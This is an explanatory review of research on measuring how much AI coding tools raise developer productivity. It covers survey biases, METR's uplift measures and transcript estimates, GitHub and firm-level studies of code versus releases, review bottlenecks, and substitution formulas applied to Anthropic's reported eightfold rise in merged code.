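Companies that develop AI also survey their own staff about it, and unclear questions can matter more in these surveys because the companies use the answers to help judge risk. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

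Anthropic later appeared to put the productivity gain from its Mythos model at 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the public can't tell what the figure means. It could mean that the same tasks take a quarter of the time, that employees finish four times as many tasks, or that their work is worth four times as much.

### Perceived and objective results across studies

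In their review, Wittig and colleagues compared what developers reported with what researchers measured in the 27 studies that explicitly aimed to examine productivity.

| Type of marker | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers | 64 (71%) | 6 (7%) | 15 (17%) | 5 (6%) | 90 |
| Objective | 42 (55%) | 11 (14%) | 23 (30%) | 1 (1%) | 77 |

Objective results were less often positive and about twice as likely to be negative. This fits the idea that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps, but it's much weaker evidence than a trial that compares beliefs and results for the same people, because the two rows draw on different mixes of studies, tools and tasks. Many of the objective markers are counts of code or pull requests, which aren't reliable measures of help either.

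The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. Wittig and colleagues point out that people who disagree with a positive statement may look neutral even if the tool harmed them. None of the 37 results based on the share of people giving each answer was negative, compared with 10 of the 76 results that researchers had tested statistically.

The review covers 187 markers, and this variety makes it hard to find out how much each factor contributes. Even for the time a task takes, some researchers used a clock, others asked developers for a percentage, and others asked them how strongly they agreed with a statement. Reviewers can compare the direction of such results, but not the size of the effect.

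When studies asked developers for their opinions of the AI itself, however, five of eight results were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. Developers can evidently criticize a tool and still believe it helps them.

### Why researchers still ask

Surveys are cheap and can reach many more people than trials. METR's survey had over 20 times as many participants as its first trial. A company can also survey its employees about a model it hasn't released, which outside researchers can't test. Redwood Research criticizes the 4x figure but still considers the views of employees, managers and leaders one of the best available ways to estimate how much such models speed up work.

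Surveys can also include people who would refuse to join a trial, and work that participants would keep out of one. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR (2026) hopes that carefully chosen survey questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, can still produce useful evidence when trials become impractical.

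Developers' own reports are the most direct evidence of their satisfaction, frustration and mental effort. Interviews can also reveal benefits that nobody thought to measure. Some developers at BNY Mellon told Chen and colleagues that they felt more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt coworkers or search websites for help.

Developers know less about how their use of AI affects other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, contrasts two findings. In a 2025 survey by the DORA research programme, most respondents felt that AI had boosted their work, while data from the analytics company Faros AI showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing pull requests. Both findings can be accurate if the extra reviewing falls on colleagues.

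Researchers can make surveys more reliable by asking about what people can judge. METR's trial suggests that developers can report how many minutes a task took, at least when they work on one task at a time, and have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most. They are much worse at estimating AI's overall effect. A company could therefore ask developers to record their time and randomly assign which tasks they do with AI. If that isn't possible, it can at least let developers answer that AI cost them time as well as that it saved them time, and survey the same people again later.

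METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about gains across a company. Managers and researchers can compare more people than a single developer can, though a manager who chose the tool may be reluctant to say it failed. METR suggests making willingness-to-pay questions more realistic by actually taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month. People who knew this could happen would have a reason to think harder about what access was worth to them.

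METR (2026) used estimates from a language model instead of the developers' own. For 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, the model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The method costs little to run and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the time without AI is still a guess. METR treats the results as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

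## Time saved on chosen tasks and value gained

Even an accurate estimate of the time an assistant saves can overstate how much it helps. Suppose a researcher and an agent build a data dashboard in one hour, when the researcher would have needed 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speedup on the task, but if nobody would have spent 20 hours on the dashboard, AI has not freed 19 hours for other work. The benefit is the value of the dashboard minus the hour spent building it.

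### Three measures of uplift

In a 2026 note, METR defines three kinds of uplift. "Old tasks" are the ones a person would do in a typical day if AI were not available. "New tasks" are the ones they choose when AI is available, including any they still do by hand.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with it |
| Uplift in value | Value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without it |
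| Uplift on new tasks | Time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with it |

Under certain assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI then doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but doesn't change it on documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

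The old tasks used to take eight hours and now take six, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours and would take 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. For value, METR assumes this formula:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Value rises from √16 = 4 before AI to √32 ≈ 5.66 with it, a gain of 41%. Under the formula, each extra pull request adds less value than the one before, unless the engineer also writes more documents.

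The gain in value must be between 33% and 50%. The old mix of work now takes six hours, so the engineer could do a third more of everything in an eight-hour day. Switching to a better mix can only add to that, so value rises by at least 33%. For the upper limit, consider that without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new tasks in eight hours. If the new day were worth more than one and a half times the old one, those two-thirds would have been worth more than the old day, and the engineer should have been doing them before AI.

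The three measures diverge when AI greatly changes how long one task takes. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour. Over a 40-hour week, the engineer goes from 20 documents and 4 pull requests to 20 of each.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
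| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

With this value formula, if AI makes pull requests g times as fast, the three factors are 2g ÷ (1 + g), √g and (1 + g) ÷ 2. At g = 100, they are about 2, 10 and 50. Someone who timed only the new tasks would conclude that the engineer was 50 times as productive, even though the work was worth only ten times as much.

### When the order fails

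*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, sets out the assumptions. People must divide their time to get the most value from it, and doing twice as much of everything must be worth twice as much. METR adds that people must know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in its early-2025 trial clearly didn't. People may also choose tasks in order to learn a tool, or because nobody rewards them for choosing better ones.

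Suppose the engineer in the first example enjoys working with the agent and spends seven hours a day on pull requests, leaving one for documents. Each pull request takes half as long with AI, so the engineer finishes 14 pull requests and one document. That work would take 15 hours without AI, which makes the uplift on new tasks +88%. But its value is √14 ≈ 3.74, which is 6% lower than before AI.

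### Tasks that are worth doing only when cheap

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors started building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first attempt. He had not used earlier tools for this, although they had already made the job easier.

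His earlier choices limit how much the apps can be worth to him. Suppose an app takes 100 hours by hand, took 10 with the earlier tools and takes one now. Compared with building it by hand, he saves 99 hours. But he chose not to build it when it would have taken 10 hours, so it was presumably worth less than 10 hours of his time, and his gain is less than nine hours. As Cunningham and Whitfill point out, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor, because the time a task would have taken by hand has no upper limit.

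They suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey seem to have noticed the difference, since they reported a larger gain in speed than in value. But the gap between reported productivity and economic growth isn't strong evidence of substitution, because workers misjudging their speed would also produce it.

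Substitution can also go unnoticed within a category of work. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They estimated that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%, and that these tasks account for roughly 11% of work weighted by wages. METR objects that the 80% comes from specific requests, such as translating one paragraph into French, but the calculation applies it to all the translation a person used to do. People may be asking for translations they would otherwise have done without. If enough of the requests are like this, completing them five times faster could add almost no value.

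### Estimating time savings from transcripts

METR's study of its own staff's Claude Code sessions measures time savings on new tasks, and only on the ones people did with that tool. METR's Amy Deng turned the 5,305 transcripts into a daily figure for each person in four steps:

1. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts by summarizing what the agent did, leaving the changes to the code intact.
2. GPT-5 judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results without AI. Its instructions were to count nothing for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
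3. Deng added up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once, however many agents the person was using.
4. Dividing the time without AI by the time with it gave a time savings factor.

Someone who typed in 12 windows would have spent two hours by this count. If GPT-5 estimated that the day's results would take eight hours of unassisted work, the factor would be 4.

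The seven people's factors ran from 2.1x to 11.6x, and METR's wider range of 1.5x to 13x allows for variation between days. Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members had estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated eight more from finished pull requests and descriptions of the work. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, which is accurate enough to tell a 1x saving from a 10x one, but not 3x from 5x.

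GPT-5 mostly overestimated, giving longer times than the humans did for most of the 34. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining. It also judged each transcript separately, so when someone gave up on a session and started again, it could credit the same work twice. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all of their estimates were lower than the model's. Counting time in ten-minute windows could overstate or understate the time spent, because one short message counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as nothing.

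Deng treats the factors as an upper bound because of the model's high estimates and the kinds of task that end up in the transcripts. The bound is "soft" because someone could gain even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, though Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven.

One session shows how large time-savings factors can arise. A staff member sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a set of requirements. GPT-5 estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, which gave a time-savings factor of 196. Without the agent, the person would probably have tried two or three of the tools and picked one, rather than spend 13 hours comparing them all.

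### Selection and substitution

Two effects make time savings on AI-assisted tasks larger than the overall benefit. Selection means people use AI where it helps most and do the rest of their work without it. Substitution means they take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Selection would occur even if people's tasks stayed the same.

Nadia, a hypothetical developer, used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings. AI makes her coding four times as fast, so her usual code takes an hour. She spends the three hours she saves building internal tools that would have taken 12 hours without AI.

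| What the comparison covers | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work she does with AI | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4x |
| Everything she does now | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5x |
| Everything she did before | 8 hours | 5 hours | 1.6x |

A transcript study would report an uplift of 4x. Including the meetings corrects for selection and gives 2.5x, the uplift on new tasks. Leaving out the internal tools gives 1.6x, the uplift on old tasks. If Nadia chooses her work well, and METR's other assumptions hold, her gain in value is between 1.6x and 2.5x. If she built the tools for fun and nobody uses them, she has gained no value, because her employer gets the same code and meetings as before.

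Correcting for selection requires only a record of the hours worked without AI. Substitution is harder to correct for because developers have to say what they would have done without AI. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that an average of 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2025). This average is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. In Deng's validation sample, one person said that three and a half out of eight pull requests would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

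In METR's late-2025 trial, selection worked in the opposite direction, because developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Substitution may also have affected the trial, since some developers told METR that with agents they attempted different types of task that suited the AI. METR's trials therefore probably measured something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones. Giving everyone the same task, as in the Fable 5 pilot, removes both effects, but it also excludes any benefit from choosing better work.

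### Epoch AI's estimate from the Codex repository

The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code. It analysed 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how many hours each pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It spread those hours evenly over the days when the contributor made commits for that pull request.

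In the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI assistance on 8% of their working days, up from 2% (two of 101 days) a year earlier. The share was about 1% for the rest of 2025, then rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026.

The result is not quite direct proof of a speedup. Nobody could do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day and still sleep, but if an engineer works on something for three days and commits it all on the third, all the hours count toward that day. Whether a day reaches 24 hours also depends on which model estimates the work. The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the 8%, since a model that always overestimates would do so in both years, although a change in how often people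 commit could still distort the trend.

Selection within coding affects Epoch's data less than Deng's, because Epoch's include merged code whether or not the contributor used AI for it. They also exclude agent sessions that produced no merged code. But Epoch doesn't know how long anyone worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor, and Deng's 34 checks don't apply to Epoch's version of the method. Substitution affects both studies equally. Epoch describes its result as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

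### The value of newly feasible work

Some new work is more than a luxury. At Anthropic, it included tests and documentation, which teams often neglect, and small repairs that people had long put off. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Another employee ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. Uplift on old tasks doesn't measure the value of any of this work.

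According to The Decoder's *Claude survey*, Anthropic surveyed 81,000 Claude users, and among those who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48% named being able to do new things as the main benefit and 40% named speed. The sample was strongly biased, and being able to do something new doesn't make it worth doing, but the answers suggest that measuring time savings misses much of what people like about AI. If someone couldn't have done a task at all without AI, the time it would have taken by hand is infinite, so uplift on new tasks no longer sets a useful upper limit on value.

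Some of the new work never becomes code. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. A separate company survey found that technical staff commonly used agents for analysis, research and planning. An hour of research that stops a team from building the wrong feature is worth a lot, but it leaves no commit, just like an hour of aimless prompting, and token counts don't show which of the two took place.

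### Several agents at once

Trials can also understate the benefit of AI. METR's first trial had developers do one task at a time, but a developer with several agents can start a second task while the first is running.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer needs 10 minutes to describe it, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer needs another 10 to check the result. That saves no time on a single task, but a developer who starts three such tasks in a row can finish them all in 80 minutes instead of 180.

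In the transcript study, the person with the 11.6x factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged 1.05 to 1.5 and had factors of 2.1x to 6.3x. METR doesn't claim that running more agents caused the difference, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. Still, Deng thinks future trials should let people work on several tasks at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users already manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

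The gain lasts only until the developer runs out of attention. If checking each result took 50 minutes instead of 10, the three tasks would need 180 minutes of the developer's own time, and running them in parallel would save nothing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

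### Estimating value from code output

Employers rarely have a direct measure of value. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) could see that an AI tool had increased the amount of code but could not value the increase in pounds. The company relied instead on less direct signs, such as lower staff turnover and whether people had more free time.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to estimate the value gained from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. The simplest version of the model has the same form as METR's document example, with value equal to √(code × other work). Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about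 2.8, times the value.

That figure barely changes with how well extra code substitutes for other research work. If it were a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time out of coding, so they would have had to code more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much, which would have freed many hours for everything else. If it were a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, and a speedup of about five times would have been enough. The gain is between 2.7x and 3x in both cases.

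Other assumptions affect the estimate more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished pull requests were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Adjusting for longer code as well lowers Kwa's range to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

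Kwa's best guess is about 2.5x, but others at METR disagree. The 50% share of time spent coding is also a guess. Lowering it to 30% reduces the simplest formula's result from 2.8x to 1.9x. Like METR's inequality, the model assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most valuable. Kwa doubts that they always do, partly because writing code with AI is fun, and gives an example from METR in which someone redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

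## From more code to finished software

Extra code is valuable to an employer only if it becomes software that people use. Two large studies, one of public projects on GitHub and the other inside companies, found that developers produced much more code with AI coding agents, but the amount of finished software rose far less.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced at each step before and after they adopted a tool, and compared the change with the change among similar developers a year earlier. These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

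| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

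Each column except the last covers one generation of tool, and the last is their sum, apart from rounding. For a developer who has adopted all three generations, the estimated total gain is 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Developers who start working beside an agent such as Claude Code change 741% more lines, or more than eight times as many, but publish only 20% more releases.

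No developer in the study went through all three steps. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 2022 group averaged about 18 commits a week before adoption, compared with about 6 for the later groups. Adding the effects assumes that they would all apply to the same person.

Agents that work alone have no release figure because they can't publish releases. They increase the number of pull requests more than the number of commits, probably because they open pull requests as well as write code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later steps.

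### How well the GitHub comparison holds up

Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy, so Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with developers who had opened a pull request on the matching day a year earlier and had been about as active in the previous 12 weeks.

They then ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Commits jumped when people adopted either tool. The researchers found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, but Docker users' commits settled at 23% above the comparison group's. Docker may itself help developers, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could add to their estimates.

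That bias would explain only a small part of the 109% rise in commits with agents, but it would matter more for releases, where the whole effect is 20%. The researchers report that both non-AI tools had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every step, which makes it less likely that busy periods explain the release figure.

Adopters may still differ from other developers. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and published 29% more releases, while users of Copilot's agent made 43% more commits and published about 1% more releases. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted people who were better at using agents. The study can't separate these explanations, and an employer can't tell from either tool's figures what would happen if it gave an agent to developers who hadn't asked for one.

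The percentages also average individual developers' gains rather than measure the increase in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, working beside an agent raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A company whose developers all code full time should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

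Releases are hard to compare because one may fix a spelling mistake and another may contain a year's work. If teams with agents put more into each release, the count understates their progress. The researchers also had to exclude anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This removed most developers, including any whose first release came after they got an agent.

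The release figures therefore come from a smaller group than the commit figures, which could explain some of the drop between them. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers found the same pattern among developers with different levels of earlier activity.

Finally, the study covers only public projects. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the public data identified 24% of the people using its async agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use of it. The results may fairly represent developers who work in public, but they provide little information about the other three-quarters of the agent's users.

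### New apps with few users

A release can also go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four app stores to see whether more software was reaching the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

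The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores, the three with suitable data. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

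The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may not have time to find and try twice as many. The researchers can't tell which. These figures are also weaker evidence than the developer comparison, because they show trends across whole stores with no comparison group. Still, anyone who measured AI's benefit by counting new apps would conclude that it grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, even though the number of people using those apps did not indicate such growth.

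Downloads and ratings can also miss benefits. A free app that 50 people use every day at work may be worth more than a game that 5,000 people try once. Software that a company builds for its own staff never appears in a public store.

### The queue for code review

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the economists Chen and Stratton (2026), covers much of the work that the GitHub data leaves out. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records connect code on GitHub with calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks and mark them finished. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

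The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They argue that the timing often depends on legal approval, security checks and small pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a well-run firm might approve tools faster and also improve faster even without AI.

Firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests after adopting agents. These increases are much smaller than in the GitHub study, partly because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who never used the agent. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

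Finished work was measured by the number of resolved Jira issues, meaning tasks whose code was already in use. This number did not rise significantly with agents, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than 12%. Firms also did not finish significantly more "epics", Jira's name for whole features or projects.

A smaller gain could still be useful. At a firm with 200 engineers, 10% more finished work would be like hiring 20 more. The August estimates allow for a gain of that size, but they exclude a gain in finished tasks as large as the gain in pull requests.

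Teams might also have resolved the same number of issues but made each one bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. They also checked whether firms had used the time saved to employ fewer people. They found no significant change in total staff and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers was less precise, so a cut of 10% is still possible.

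Review is the most likely bottleneck for the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

A modest rise in pull requests can cause a long review queue. In a hypothetical team, reviewers have time for 25 reviews a week. Developers submit 20 pull requests a week, and one in ten needs a second review, for a total of 22 reviews. With an agent, developers submit 25 pull requests and one in five needs a second review, for a total of 30. The queue then grows by five reviews every week until reviewers find more time or developers submit less. Developers submit 25% more pull requests, but the team can finish only about 4% more than before, because each one now needs an average of 1.2 reviews.

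The same team would look successful on a dashboard that counts opened pull requests. Even a count of merged pull requests would show some improvement while the queue got longer.

### Newer results and possible delays

Some of the benefit may take time to appear. Developers have to learn how to use an agent, and a large feature can take many months to reach customers. In the GitHub study, releases rose gradually after adoption, but the results stop at 30 weeks. A project that releases once a year could easily show no effect in that time.

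Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November 2026 with data up to August. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The update covers 655 firms, and its estimates of agents' effects are larger than in the previous version.

| Outcome after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
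| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, gains above 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significance |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's limit, so it would be out of date to say that agents bring companies no more finished work. Better agents and more practice could both have raised the estimate, but the set of firms also changed. The main pattern remains, because pull requests rose more than twice as much as resolved issues.

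The GitHub study offers some evidence that better models seem to explain more of the growth in commits than practice does. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off in 2025, before rising sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

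Review had also slowed in the November data. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56%. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a review to start, and the review itself took about 59% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 23% less labour on coding and 43% more on review.

Hiring more people may not clear the queue quickly. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and new employees take time to learn it. AI could help, but people still did most of the reviewing even though 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

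Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341%. Forecasts this far ahead depend heavily on the model, but the difference shows how much review speed could affect output.

Woodruff worries that managers will respond by making review look faster, for instance by letting a model approve more changes or setting a target for merge times. Time to approval would fall whether reviewers were understanding the code faster or had stopped reading it. Woodruff argues that the current delay may be useful, because reviewers are catching problems in the extra code, and firms reported no significant change in bugs per developer.

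The gap may also have causes other than review. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, suggests that engineers may be using the time they save to test or to clean up old code, and that cautious companies may be using AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring these things, so it has an interest in the question, but both suggestions are reasonable. This work might not produce more features, though some of it could still be useful later.

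### Why faster coding has a limit

Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula that Kwa also uses for AI research:

U = [b × g^(s − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

Here U is the factor by which the value of someone's work rises, b is the share of their time they spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes their coding. The ease of substitution, s, is how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work such as design and review. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that people then divide their time in the most valuable way.

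When s is close to 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When s is 1, the formula becomes g^b, which gives the square-root rule for someone who spends half their time coding. When s is above 1, extra code can replace much of the other work.

Suppose a developer spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. With b = 0.5, g = 8 and s = 0.25, the calculation is:

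1. 8^(−0.75) ≈ 0.21
2. 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 ≈ 0.605
3. 0.605^(−1.33) ≈ 1.95

In this example, coding becomes eight times as fast, but the value of the developer's work does not quite double. The developer spends about 1.4 hours coding instead of four and still produces 2.8 times as much code. The time spent on everything else rises by about 65%, to 6.6 hours.

Speeding up coding further would help little. As g grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and U approaches its upper limit of 0.5^(−1.33), or about 2.52.

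| Ease of substitution (s) | U when coding is 8 times as fast | Highest possible U |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 | No limit |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured all three for the same group of developers. The table shows how much the answer depends on s.

The value of 0.25 comes from a related model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their autocomplete results. In their model, each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the output of one step rises by a factor A, the next step's output rises by this factor:

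[w × A^(1 − 1/s) + (1 − w)]^(1 ÷ (1 − 1/s))

The weight w measures how much a step depends on the one before it. The best fit was w = 0.75 and s = 0.25. Starting from the 228% rise in lines, the formula predicts increases of 54% in files (the measured increase was 51%), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The match is fairly close, but the researchers chose two numbers to fit only five results, and they describe the exercise as suggestive.

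Their formula holds the human effort at each later step fixed. With a weight of 0.5 and s = 0.25, even unlimited code would raise the next step's output by only 26%, compared with 152% in the first formula. The first formula gives a larger increase because developers can move all four hours they no longer spend coding to other work and do twice as much of it.

A company can therefore affect how much it gains from an agent. Reviewers fall further behind if developers use the time they save to write more code, but more of the code gets finished if they spend it reviewing one another's work. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have moved some labour to review.

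### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa uses the first formula in reverse, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa calls this increase in total code M. It differs from the coding speedup g because people may also change how long they spend coding. The two are related by:

M = g^s ÷ U^(s − 1)

If M = 8 and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, each value of s implies a speedup, a new share of time spent coding, and a gain in value.

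| s | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The gain hardly changes between the last three rows, partly by chance. The effect of s nearly cancels out when M is about 7.4, which is close to the value of 8 used here. If Anthropic had merged 30 times as much code, the same three values of s would give gains from 3.5x to 8.5x.

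Kwa considers a coding share of 3.5% implausibly low and concludes that s is probably at least 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.25 from GitHub. At 0.25, Anthropic's researchers would have to code about 270 times as fast and spend only about 35 minutes of a 40-hour week on it. However, Kwa's estimate is about a researcher's whole job, while the one from GitHub is about successive steps in producing software. The definition of coding also matters, because hours spent reading an agent's code could count as either coding or review.

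The figures in the table assume that AI doesn't use more lines for the same job. If it does, the eightfold increase in lines overstates the increase in useful code, and the conflict is smaller. Kwa accepts that it might, but doubts that this inflates the eightfold figure by more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code in the earlier quarter, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones.

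Nate Rush, who worked on METR's randomized trials, agrees that researchers could plausibly be twice as productive but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5 times than eight. By the square-root rule, that would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive.

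The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months. If people who rarely code stopped contributing, the average would rise even if nobody else wrote more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

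The pace of research can rise less than researchers' output. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with larger gains in researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. Without more computing power, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of about 1.77, and doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

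## Code quality, maintenance and skill

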